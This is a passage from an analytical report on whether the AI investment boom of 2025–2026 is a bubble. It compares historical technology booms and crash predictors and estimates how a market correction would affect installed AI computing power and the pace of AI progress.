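Even an investor who could pick out the industries that would crash might have sold too early. In those 21 cases, prices peaked an average of five or six months after the industry qualified, and gained another 30 percent before then. Precious metal shares in the late 1970s gained another 107 percent. In nine of the cases the fall began within three months, but German technology shares qualified in March 1998 and didn't peak until February 2000, 23 months later.

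Crashes were usually abrupt once they started. In 17 of the 21 American cases, the industry lost at least 20 percent in a single month.

### Warning signs

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for anything that distinguished the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Five signs were more common before a crash:

- **Volatility.** The industry's share prices had begun to swing more from day to day.
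- **New shares.** More companies had gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5 percent within a year. In March 1999, 48 percent of American software companies had done so.
- **Acceleration.** Most of the two-year gain had come in the second year.
- **Young companies.** Newer companies' shares had risen more than those of older ones.
- **An expensive market.** The whole stock market's price had risen relative to its average earnings over ten years, a measure known as the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE).

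Heavy trading didn't help distinguish the booms that ended in busts from those that didn't, because it was common in both. Sales growth didn't help in the American sample either, though it had some predictive value abroad. This weakens the argument that AI shares are safer because AI revenue is growing fast, although sales growth doesn't measure whether revenue covers the cost of construction.

When many possible signs are tested on only 40 cases, some will appear to work by luck. The economists adjusted for this and still found at least five signs that helped predict returns.

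Deutsche Bank bases its own list of signs on 19 technologies over more than 200 years. 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026) gives the thresholds. "Frontier shares" are shares in the companies closest to the new technology.

| Signal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frontier shares have doubled in two years | On |
| Frontier shares have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50 percent in that time | On |
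| CAPE is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average | On |
| A frontier index weighted by company size has beaten an equally weighted one by 25 percent in two years | Off |
| The number of frontier shares has doubled in three years | Off |

In past cycles with three signals on, frontier shares fell by a median of 67 percent from peak to trough. The study covers only 19 technologies, so this median can't be based on many cases.

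Deutsche Bank's three signals also overlap with the evidence from Greenwood and colleagues. The first two are close to the conditions that Greenwood and colleagues used to select run-ups, so the fact that both are on should add little to an estimate that already accounts for the 53 percent crash rate. The third resembles one of the warning signs in their study.

The fourth signal, which measures whether a few giant companies account for most of the gains, is off. AI-related shares made up about 30 percent of the value of the 100 largest American companies, down from 37 percent in 2025. The bank's analysts think investors may be spreading their money more widely. The fall in AI share prices since June would also lower the percentage, even if investors had not changed strategy.

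Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes the analysts as writing that history doesn't necessarily point to an imminent slump. They note that a recession or a shortage of funding usually set off past shakeouts, and they consider both unlikely soon. Their confidence about funding is questionable, because borrowing had already become much more expensive for neoclouds such as CoreWeave.

### Three ways to predict the end

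The warning signs indicate danger but not when a boom will end. Three other methods are meant to estimate the timing, using the time since a technology's launch, the total spent on it, or its place in a longer historical pattern.

Deutsche Bank found that shares in information technologies usually peaked relative to the market about 5.4 years after commercial launch, then lost a median of half that relative gain over the next five years. 中财网's *200年股市研究警示：AI投资黄金期2027或结束* (2026) reports that the 5.4-year figure comes from only seven of the 19 technologies. A peak 5.4 years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would fall in the spring of 2028.

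The result depends on the choice of launch date. OpenAI began selling access to an earlier language model in June 2020, and counting from then would put the peak in November 2025. The method predicts when AI shares will stop beating other shares. They could still rise after that, but more slowly than the rest of the market.

**Total spending.** The "rule of 25" is the claim that a technology boom ends when total spending on the technology reaches about 25 percent of a year's GDP. *Rule of 25 & 250 years of history suggests the AI bubble* (Mark, 2026) summarizes three American cases from an article in *Barron's*. The third column below shows the GDP at which each total would equal exactly 25 percent.

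| Boom | Total spent | GDP implied by 25 percent | When US GDP was about that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1860s | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | Mid-1860s, as the boom began |
| Electrification, 1920s | $26.1 billion | $104 billion | 1929, as the boom ended |
| Internet, 1990s | $1.5 trillion | $6 trillion | About 1990, well before the boom |

The three cases agree only because they are compared with GDP at different points in the cycle. Clemen (2026), in *Is the AI Spending Bubble About to Burst?*, says that the railroad figure uses GDP at the start of the cycle, but the electricity figure matches GDP at the end. American GDP was about $10 trillion in 2000, so using GDP at the end of the internet boom, as with electricity, would give 15 percent instead of 25 percent.

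What to include matters just as much. Telecom companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. If it rose evenly, it totaled about $500 billion over the six years, or 5 percent of GDP in 2000. The $1.5 trillion must include much other spending, perhaps on ordinary office computers.

The rule also fails in Britain, where total railway spending came to about 14 percent of GDP in the 1830s, 28 percent in the 1840s and 15 to 20 percent in the 1860s. The 1840s total is close to the rule's 25 percent, but railway companies spent most of it after share prices peaked in July 1845. Between the start of 1844 and the peak, they spent less than 4 percent of a year's GDP. An investor who waited for spending to reach 25 percent before selling would have held railway shares through most of the crash.

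For AI, Mark sets the threshold at $7.5 trillion, a quarter of a $30 trillion economy. Exponential View counts about $1.6 trillion of spending from 2024 to 2026, which leaves $5.9 trillion. An essay in Fortune (2026) projects spending of $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, which would reach the threshold between late 2032 and mid-2034. At $1.5 trillion a year, the rate Bain thinks construction is heading for, spending would reach it around the end of 2030. Clemen calls the rule "useful, if imperfect", but it is not much use for timing because it rests on three cases and its definition shifts.

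**Long waves.** The economist Carlota Perez divides each technological revolution into two periods. During the "installation" period, investors speculate and companies build infrastructure, often until a major crash. During the "deployment" period that follows, the technology spreads through the whole economy. HB Wealth's *Bubbles and Breakthroughs* (2026) describes the current enthusiasm for AI as typical of the early installation period.

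Perez's book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) dates the start of five technological revolutions to 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971, and the crises that ended their installation periods to about 1793, 1848, 1893, 1929 and 2001. The installation periods therefore lasted roughly 22, 19, 18, 21 and 30 years.

If AI began a new revolution in 2022, intervals of 18 to 30 years would put its turning point between 2040 and 2052. But AI runs on computers, and Perez starts the computer revolution in 1971. If AI belongs to that revolution, the dot-com crash was that revolution's installation crisis, and AI is now part of deployment. The theory therefore places the main crash either a quarter of a century ago or at least 14 years from now.

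Perez's theory may not be suited to predicting when a boom will end. michaelburnett3, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, stresses that Perez claims only that the structure repeats, not that cycles are equally long. Smaller booms and busts can also occur within either period of a revolution. The three British railway manias all fall within what Perez would count as one revolution, so the theory would have been little help to an investor deciding whether to sell in 1845.

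### What each method implies for AI

To apply the crash rate of Greenwood and colleagues to AI, we need to know when AI shares met the study's criteria. The chip index was at about 5,900 in July 2024, judging by its later fall and recovery, and reached 14,635 on June 22, 2026, a gain of almost 150 percent in just under two years. The wider market rose much less, so the gain relative to the market was probably a little over 100 percentage points. Chip shares therefore seem to have met the criteria in the spring or early summer of 2026, but not to have reached the 150 percent level at which 12 of 15 industries crashed.

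At least two of the five warning signs were also present. The run-up accelerated, as the index rose only about 20 percent from July 2024 to the end of 2025 and then doubled in six months. The market as a whole was expensive by the CAPE measure. The flotations of SpaceX and Anthropic look like a third sign, although that sign is based on how many companies issue shares, not how much money they raise.

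The next table compares the methods. The last column converts each fall into a level of the chip index, which closed at 9,362 on December 4. The conversion is rough for Gildea and Deutsche Bank because they tracked other groups of shares.

| Method | Forecast date | Probability or size of fall | Chip index after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rise in seven past booms | Share price peak in June 2024 (range March 2023 to May 2027) | None given | – |
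| Greenwood and colleagues | Crash by about mid-2028, if there is one | 53% chance of a fall of at least 40% | 8,781 or lower |
| Gildea | None for the peak; fall measured over the three years after it | 75% chance of a bust; median fall of 58% | About 6,150 |
| Deutsche Bank | Peak relative to the market in spring 2028 | Median fall of 67% with three signals on | About 4,830 |
| Rule of 25 | End of 2030 to mid-2034 | None given | – |
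| Perez | About 2001, or 2040 to 2052 | None given | – |

The methods give future dates from 2027 to 2052, and two of them can also give a date that has already passed. Some of these dates are compatible because the methods predict different events. For example, AI shares could crash in 2027, recover, and fall behind the rest of the market after 2028, and AI could still be in Perez's installation period in 2040.

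Estimates of how likely a bust is are easier to reconcile than estimates of when it will come. Before the sell-off began in June, a reasonable estimate would have been about a 50% chance of a severe fall within two years and perhaps a 75% chance of an eventual bust, with wide margins of error around both.

Those estimates are now out of date, because the chip index has already fallen 36 percent. Another fall of about 6 percent, to 8,781, would meet Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash, though they use monthly figures, so a brief dip would not count. The chance of reaching that level by mid-2028 must be well above 53 percent, because chip shares often move by 6 percent in a day.

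A crash of this kind would not prove that the boom was over. The index also fell by about 40 percent between July 2024 and April 2025, and then quadrupled in 14 months. From its December 4 close, it would have to fall another 34 percent to match Gildea's median decline and another 48 percent to match Deutsche Bank's.

If June 2026 turns out to be the peak, the first table gives a rough timetable for what would follow. Chip shares would reach their low in August 2028 if they fell for the median 26 months, with a range from June 2027 to September 2030. Construction spending would peak in about May 2027 with the median lag, or as late as mid-2029 if companies were as committed as the British railway shareholders of the 1830s.

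## Telling paying demand from speculation

Greenwood and colleagues found that fast sales growth did not distinguish the American industries that crashed from those that didn't, even though a boom with millions of paying customers ought to be safer than one in which buyers only hope to resell. Other researchers have looked for better signs in how people expected to make money from a technology, who invested in it, and what started the boom.

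### Goldfarb and Kirsch's four factors

Goldfarb and Kirsch studied the commercial history of 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and read old newspapers to learn what investors believed about each. They tested their explanation on 30 newer technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. They found a clear boom and bust in radio, weaker ones in the telephone and television, and none in insulin, although insulin transformed the treatment of sick children.

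Goldfarb and Kirsch think four things make a bubble more likely. One is uncertainty about who will profit, as in the early days of radio, because investors with different theories then bid up the whole sector. A strong patent can prevent this by settling the question early.

To speculate on a technology, investors also need companies devoted to it, which Goldfarb and Kirsch call "pure plays". When a large, varied company develops a technology, speculators can't buy shares in that technology alone. Nvidia has been a pure play on AI for years, and data centers brought in $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion revenue in one recent quarter, according to Wang and Chen.

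Then there has to be a story that many people find convincing, often because of a single event. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public. It was harder to tell an exciting story about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic.

The last factor is novice investors, meaning people new to investing or to that kind of asset. Novices are hard to count in old records, so Goldfarb and Kirsch partly relied on how many months of an average worker's wages it took to buy an average share. Easier access to the market in London helps explain why the Brush lighting system set off a boom there but not in Cleveland.

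The early telephone industry met some of these conditions but had few novice investors. In 1879 the company that owned Alexander Graham Bell's patents could sell its $100 shares for only $50. Within months its main rival, Western Union, agreed to stay out of the telephone business, and the last of the shares sold for $600. But the company had only 338 shareholders, and even the smaller ones held about $1,100 in shares on average, three times an ordinary worker's yearly pay. A successor company's shares later doubled in 17 months and then lost half their value. Goldfarb and Kirsch are unsure whether to call any of this a bubble.

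The theory is partly circular, because Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble also includes novices and a recognizable story. The fairer test is whether the factors predict booms and busts, whether or not these are called bubbles. Goldfarb and Kirsch also acknowledge that rising prices attract novices, so novices may be a symptom of a boom as well as a cause. And some technologies that should have had bubbles according to the theory never did.

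### AI by the same standards

Goldfarb and Kirsch applied their ideas to AI in June 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public. They argue in *SpaceX's Record IPO Tests the Limits of Narrative Driven Valuation* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) that the company combined deep uncertainty with a compelling story and a charismatic leader. Investors valued it at about $2 trillion, but the research firm Morningstar thought its rockets and satellite internet were worth $780 billion. Most of the difference depended on AI, especially a plan to put data centers in orbit by 2028.

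They still declined to call SpaceX a bubble. They advised investors to state exactly what they are betting on, including the 2028 deadline, and watch whether the evidence improves or the story changes. They expect the deadline to slip and investors to move on to another story.

SpaceX is an extreme case. Its AI business earned about 11 cents for each dollar of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, while customers across the industry spent about 30 cents on AI for each dollar that data center builders spent on chips. The journalist Derek Thompson has become less convinced that AI as a whole is a bubble, because revenue is surging along with spending. He cites the payments company Stripe's statement that AI companies are growing revenue faster than any other generation it has seen.

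In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) replies that the companies now leading in AI may not keep the profits. Chinese developers offer models almost as good at a fraction of the price, so today's leaders could end up more like WorldCom than Microsoft. Krugman adds that American shares were worth more relative to GDP in September 2026 than at the dot-com peak, though he is less sure about AI than he was about the housing bubble twenty years ago.

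In May 2026, Wang and Chen saw signs of a bubble in privately owned model developers, AI applications with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. They thought the largest suppliers had much stronger support from revenue. Nvidia's shares still fell 47.5 percent between October 6 and November 20, while the Nasdaq fell 17.9 percent (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

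Inexperienced investors are probably a growing part of the AI boom. The historian David Sicilia pointed them out in Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble*, and Anthropic later reserved up to a fifth of its share offering for individuals. But large companies have paid for most of the construction, so inexperienced investors affect AI share prices more than they affect the number of data centers.

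### Political and technological sparks

In *Boom and Bust*, the economic historians William Quinn and John Turner distinguish political triggers of bubbles, such as a change in taxes or regulations, from technological ones, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. They argue that political triggers do more damage because they encourage investors to move as a herd. In the late 1980s, for example, lenient property taxes, low interest rates and looser financial rules produced an enormous bubble in Japan, and the economy stayed sluggish for decades after it burst. The dot-com bubble, which had a technological trigger, did not lead to a similar slump when it burst.

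It is often hard to tell whether technology or politics set off a boom. Dot-com shares rose because of the web browser, but the telecom boom at the same time followed a change in the law in 1996. American railroads had both a new technology and government land grants. Politics had encouraged the booms before both the depression that began in 1873 and the recession of 2001, but the depression was much worse.

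Who lost the money may explain more of the difference. Banks failed in 1873, whereas shareholders and bondholders took most of the losses in 2001. The Economist treats who bears the losses as a separate factor, along with how much companies build and how long those assets last. In 2025 it scored ten historical bubbles on such factors and concluded that an AI bust would rank behind only the three giant railway busts of the 19th century.

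The AI boom began with a technological advance, but the American and Gulf governments have since encouraged it. The Economist's main worries were that technology companies' assets last only about nine years, compared with 15 for telecom assets in the 1990s, and that American households had a record 30 percent of their wealth in shares. It found the big companies' low debts somewhat reassuring. Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025) quotes the business professor Andy Wu, who similarly says that the largest technology companies seem well insulated. Those companies have since borrowed heavily, so both assessments are less reassuring now.

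A technology can be useful even if investment in it ends in a destructive bust. In a conversation published in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Jared Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" but expects it to raise productivity significantly.

### A boom and bust without foolish investors

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi proposed in 2009 that a technology's shares can soar and then collapse even if every investor is rational. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, explain the idea and test it. It works like this:

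1. A few small companies start using a new technology. Nobody knows how productive it will be, but a failure would hurt only those companies. Investors can spread this risk by owning many other shares.
2. The early results are good. Investors expect larger profits, and the shares rise.
3. Good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. If it then disappointed, it would hurt almost every company at once, and investors could no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money. They will hold the shares only at a lower price.
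4. Near the point of adoption, the extra risk can outweigh the higher expected profits, so prices fall even though the news is still good.

People looking back at a technology that succeeded would see a rise and a fall and call it a bubble. Investors at the time could not have predicted the fall, because they didn't know whether the economy would adopt the technology.

Gutierrez and Ready derive an approximation that shows when this can happen:

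log *P* ≈ log *P*₀ + *wD*

Here *P* is the share price and *P*₀ is what the price would be if the whole economy adopted the technology today. *D* is the extra value the shares would have if adoption never came and the risk stayed contained. *D* is larger when investors are more averse to risk or less certain about the technology. The weight *w* is the share of the remaining time that investors expect to pass before adoption. Good news raises *P*₀ but lowers *w*.

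Suppose *D* is 0.5 and good news raises *P*₀ by 5 percent. If *w* falls by only 0.02, the share price rises about 4 percent, but if *w* suddenly falls by 0.4, the share price drops about 14 percent. A bust therefore happens only if a small piece of good news brings expected adoption much closer.

In the simpler of Pástor and Veronesi's two models, the economy either adopts the technology on a fixed date or never does. As that date approaches, a little good news can shift expectations from no adoption to imminent adoption, and the price crashes. In their more realistic model, the economy can adopt the technology at any time, so expectations change gradually. Gutierrez and Ready found that prices in this version rose steadily under all 16 combinations of assumptions in their main test. They could produce a bubble only with assumptions they consider implausible.

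Pástor and Veronesi had reported similar results for both models, but they measured share prices relative to the companies' book value (roughly, assets minus debts). That ratio can fall while prices rise if book value grows faster.

The dot-com bust doesn't fit the theory well either. Under the theory, share prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. But Gutierrez and Ready found that profitability fell along with share prices among the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales at the end of 1996.

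For AI, they found that share prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. The sell-off since then looks more like what Pástor and Veronesi described, because Nvidia's shares fell while its earnings kept rising. But their theory requires good news about AI to cause the fall, and bad news is a simpler explanation. Reuters connected the November 5 drop to worries about funding and construction delays, and The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) connected the December 4 drop partly to OpenAI's disappointing revenue.

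### Scoring the six cases

The next table scores each technology on four signs, at or near its peak. Electricity appears twice because its two booms differed greatly. A score of 2 is reassuring, 1 is mixed or unclear, and 0 is worrying. Revenue cover and use of capacity measure demand. Source of funds scores 2 if the money came mostly from profits or owners and 0 if it was mostly borrowed. Investor experience scores 0 if novices were prominent.

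| Boom | Revenue cover | Use of capacity | Source of funds | Investor experience | Total out of 8 | Fall in prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 64% |
| American railroads, 1873 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | No index |
| British electric lighting, 1882 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 97% (one company) |
| American utilities, 1929 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 89% |
| Internet and telecoms, 2000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 78% |
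| Bitcoin, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 68% so far |
| AI, June 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 36% by December 4 |

The scores are judgments, and some rest on little evidence, especially those for investor experience. British railways score well because the lines already open paid good dividends and shareholders supplied most of the money. American utilities and Bitcoin have the same total, but the utilities had reliable customers and layers of holding-company debt, while Bitcoin had little bank debt and hardly any income from users.

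AI gets full marks for use of capacity because rents for older chips were rising. It gets only 1 for revenue cover because the 143 percent estimate leaves out electricity, staff and interest. It would have scored 2 for funding in 2024, before the hyperscalers began borrowing heavily.

A high score did not prevent a bust. British railways have the highest total, and would still have it if any one score changed by a point, but their shares lost almost two-thirds of their value. Seven booms are too few to show whether a higher score makes the fall smaller.

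The main weakness of these signs is that they describe what companies have already built. The British railway lines open in 1845 were busy and profitable, but investors lost money on lines that opened later. Comparing the planned network with the revenue it would need, as Odlyzko did, would have given a better warning. Some signs are also hard to see at the time. Carriers in 2000 kept their traffic figures secret, and the best-known estimates of unused fiber came out two years after the crash. AI investors are better off in this respect because they can look up chip rental prices.

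### Why growing demand didn't prevent busts

Traffic on British railways, American railroads and the internet kept growing through their busts, even as investors lost their money. Crypto trading, by contrast, fell along with prices. Continued use through a bust is therefore good evidence that demand was real, but it comes too late to help anyone who bought at the peak.

Investors lost money although demand grew, because companies had built for even faster growth. Competition and fixed interest payments also used up much of what those companies earned.

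Real demand might still shorten a bust by filling the spare capacity sooner. If companies have built *k* times as much as customers need, and demand grows at a rate *g* each year, the surplus lasts

ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If an industry has built twice the capacity it needs, demand would take about five years to catch up at the growth rate of British railway revenue from 1845 to 1850 (16 percent a year), and a little over seven at the growth rate of American freight from 1873 to 1879 (10 percent). After the panic of 1873, American railroad construction took eight years to pass its 1871 peak again, so the estimate is at least reasonable. It will be too short if half-finished projects keep opening after the peak, as they did in Britain.

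With internet traffic doubling every year, a network with twice the fiber it needed should have filled up within a year. But in 2004 telecom spending was still well below its boom level. Better equipment kept adding capacity to the old cables, and prices were falling by 65 percent a year, so traffic would have had to nearly triple each year to keep revenue level.

Prices give no evidence that paying demand shortens a bust. British railway shares fell for 51 months in the bust of the 1840s and American utility shares fell for 34 months after 1929, while Bitcoin's completed busts lasted a median of 12 months. Bitcoin, which had no surplus track or power stations to fill, also regained its old peaks much sooner.

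Fast growth could help AI companies more than it helped the telecom companies. The price of a token has fallen by about 90 percent in 18 months, so token use must more than quadruple each year to keep revenue level. Use has grown much faster than that, since yearly revenue has quadrupled. Even if revenue growth slowed to 50 percent a year, AI companies that had built twice the capacity they needed would fill it in less than two years. If the whole industry's revenue stopped growing, as OpenAI's did this autumn, the surplus would last until the chips wore out.

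## What a correction would do to computing power for AI

AI developers depend mainly on installed compute, the total computing power of the AI chips in service. A correction would reduce chip sales first and affect installed compute more slowly. Installed compute would keep growing for a while even if companies bought fewer chips, because the chips they already own would keep running.

### Chip sales and installed compute

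Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, of the research group Epoch AI, estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown could be due to chance or to buyers being between two generations of Nvidia chips.

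These sales figures are enough to estimate the installed total. Call the latest quarter's sales 1. If sales double every three quarters, each quarter's sales are 1.26 times those of the quarter before, so earlier quarters come to 0.79, 0.63, 0.50 and so on. The whole series adds up to

1 / (1 − 1/1.26) ≈ 4.85.

If nobody has retired any chips, installed compute is therefore about 4.85 times the latest quarter's sales. If companies buy a fraction *f* of that quarter's amount in each of the next *n* quarters, the total grows by a factor of 1 + *fn*/4.85. The table gives installed compute as a multiple of today's.

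| Computing power sold each quarter | After one year | After two years | After two years, if chips last only three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every nine months | 2.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Stays flat | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Halves at once | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Even if sales halved tomorrow, the world would have about 40 percent more computing power for AI a year later. If the boom continued, it would have 150 percent more.

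The 4.85 is slightly too high, by less than a tenth, because sales grew faster before 2024 and left fewer old chips than the series assumes. Steady growth implies almost exactly the 2.6-fold rise in installed compute that Li found for the latest year in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher average since 2022, 3.3-fold a year, because that period includes the 2023 surge. All these figures are estimates, since chip companies rarely disclose exact sales. For most chips, the top of the range in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the bottom.

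The table measures sales in computing power, which would fall less than spending because chips keep improving. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, spending on chips would have to fall by 62 percent for sales to halve in a year. American telecom companies' capital spending fell by about that much between 2000 and 2002, so the "halves" row is roughly equivalent to the telecom bust happening all at once.

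Counting operations per second may also understate how useful the new chips are. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when installed compute grew 2.6-fold.

### What would delay a cut, and what would speed it up

Owners have little reason to switch off chips they have already paid for. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $41 billion, of which about two-thirds, or $27 billion, goes to computing equipment. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it around the clock for a year costs about $440 million. Rents could fall a long way before the owner would do better by shutting down, even though investors might never get their $41 billion back.

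Long leases also delay cuts in computing power. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years. If OpenAI could no longer pay, the data center's owner would lose income but could rent the chips to someone else.

Orders for future chips are easier to cut, since companies can reduce them before delivery, as Warren and Gildea point out. Chips are also most of the cost. A company that has finished a one-gigawatt building but ordered no chips has spent about $14 billion of the $41 billion total. It can stop there and save $27 billion, or fill half the building and wait. An electricity contract that charges $440 million a year whether or not the company uses the power is too small to justify buying $27 billion of chips that nobody wants to rent. Marciniak warns that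 power contracts and locations, like processors, may lose much of their expected value in a correction.

Chip sales could therefore fall sooner than railway construction spending did in Britain, where it kept rising for two years after railway shares peaked in 1845. The effect would reach users a little later, because chips take time to install after they are delivered, which is when Epoch AI counts them.

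Local political opposition could also slow construction. UBS estimated that pauses caused by such opposition could put about 30 percent of expected US data center additions in 2028 at risk, Reuters reported. Any losses from a shortage of money would be additional. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. When installed compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60 percent of the year-end total is new. Losing 30 percent of the American additions would then make the world total at the end of 2028 smaller by 0.30 × 0.72 × 0.60, or 13 percent, which is less than two months of growth at the current rate. The loss would probably be smaller still, because some of the chips would go to other countries instead.

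### Who would cut first, and who would buy

Neoclouds would probably cut back first because they depend on borrowing. Investors seemed to agree on November 5, 2026, when CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent and three smaller data center operators, Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, each lost more than 14 percent, according to Reuters, while Amazon and Alphabet lost 2 to 3 percent. Microsoft was already tightening its oversight of some projects that neoclouds were building for it. A neocloud that loses a tenant like Microsoft may also lose its lenders, who relied on the tenant's rent.

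AI laboratories that need outside capital would be affected next. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, so it can't keep expanding unless investors keep funding it. Anthropic is in a stronger position. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and its revenue was about $17 billion. But it has committed to $900.9 billion of infrastructure, more than 22 years of spending at the third-quarter rate, so it too is counting on rapid growth.

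The hyperscalers could keep building longest. The combined cash capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. (Liberty Street Economics put the crossing a year earlier, for a slightly different group of companies.) If the two are now about equal, these companies as a group could pay for construction at today's pace without borrowing, as long as their older businesses stayed healthy and shareholders accepted smaller payouts. Losing credit alone would therefore stop their spending from growing but would not necessarily make it collapse. They might still cut spending, especially if their shareholders began to doubt the returns.

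The strongest of these companies would also be the natural buyers of cheap capacity, as Google was when it bought unused fiber after the telecom bust. A neocloud's bankruptcy would change who owns its chips without reducing the world's computing power, and would probably leave the hyperscalers with a larger share. Universities might also benefit. Marciniak cites research finding that academic teams have been losing ground in fields that need a lot of computing power.

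Customers would quickly take up cheap capacity only if demand held up. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. With demand that strong, lower rents would bring in customers whom high prices had kept out. OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn is a reason to doubt that demand would hold up. If customers caused the correction by spending less, some chips would stand idle however cheap they were.

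### Chips wear out sooner than track or fiber

An AI chip that stands idle for five years loses most of its value, whereas railway track laid in the 1840s could wait decades for traffic and fiber laid in 2000 was still useful years later. Marciniak adds that new generations quickly replace older chips and that some chips suit only particular software, while fiber can carry any kind of data.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips last several years, but says the exact figure is disputed. It thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in use. Chip lifespan has little effect on total computing power during a boom, because most chips are new. With sales doubling every nine months, half of all installed compute is less than nine months old, and only about 6 percent is more than three years old. Epoch AI therefore doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals.

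Retirements matter more once sales stop growing. If chips last three years and sales halve, installed compute keeps rising for nine quarters, because the chips being retired date from years when companies bought far fewer. After that, the chips bought at the end of the boom wear out faster than companies replace them, and the total shrinks.

In a long slump, total computing power settles at quarterly sales multiplied by the number of quarters a chip lasts. With sales at half of today's level, the total would be about 1.7 times today's if chips last four years and 2.5 times if they last six. The British railway network had no such limit, because maintaining old track cost far less than building it.

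A correction might also keep chips in use for longer. Companies retire chips partly to free up electricity for better ones, especially when a new grid connection takes years to get. In a bust, owners would have spare power and less money for replacements, so they would probably run old chips until they broke.

### How much AI progress depends on computing power

Developers can also improve AI without adding chips, by finding better training methods and data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that such algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years.

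Anthropic's training runs are smaller than many people assumed. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the technology outlet 机器之心, attributes this information to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect.

A correction would leave more than enough chips to train models on today's scale. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, assuming each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed in a common number format. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

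But laboratories also need chips to serve customers and to run the many experiments that lead to better methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithmic progress comes from experiments, a shortage of chips would slow that progress too.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely:

- **Sixfold a year.** Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined many tests into one scale of capability and found that reaching a given level takes about six times less training compute each year.
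- **16-fold to 60-fold a year.** MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at the cheapest model to reach each level between 2023 and 2025. This measures how quickly others can match an existing capability, which may be easier than reaching a new one.
- **44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.** Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with published methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs 3.7 times. The yearly rate assumes that the two gains multiply.

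Patel and Han's result covers only the first stage of training and uses public methods, so it probably misses much of what the leading laboratories have learned. If data also matters most at large scale, a correction might do more harm by cutting data budgets than by cutting the chip supply.

The next table shows how fast AI would progress, compared with its normal speed, under two extreme assumptions. In the first, algorithms improve sixfold a year whatever happens to chips. A normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 6 × 2.5, or 15, which is 3.9 doublings. A year of flat chip sales multiplies it by 6 × 1.8, or 11, which is 3.5 doublings, or 88 percent of normal speed. In the second, progress slows by the same proportion as the growth of compute. Both assume that laboratories' own computing power follows the world total.

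| Chip sales | Year | Speed if algorithms don't depend on chips | Speed if progress is proportional to compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay flat | First | 88% | 65% |
| Stay flat | Second | 80% | 40% |
| Halve | First | 79% | 37% |
| Halve | Second | 75% | 28% |

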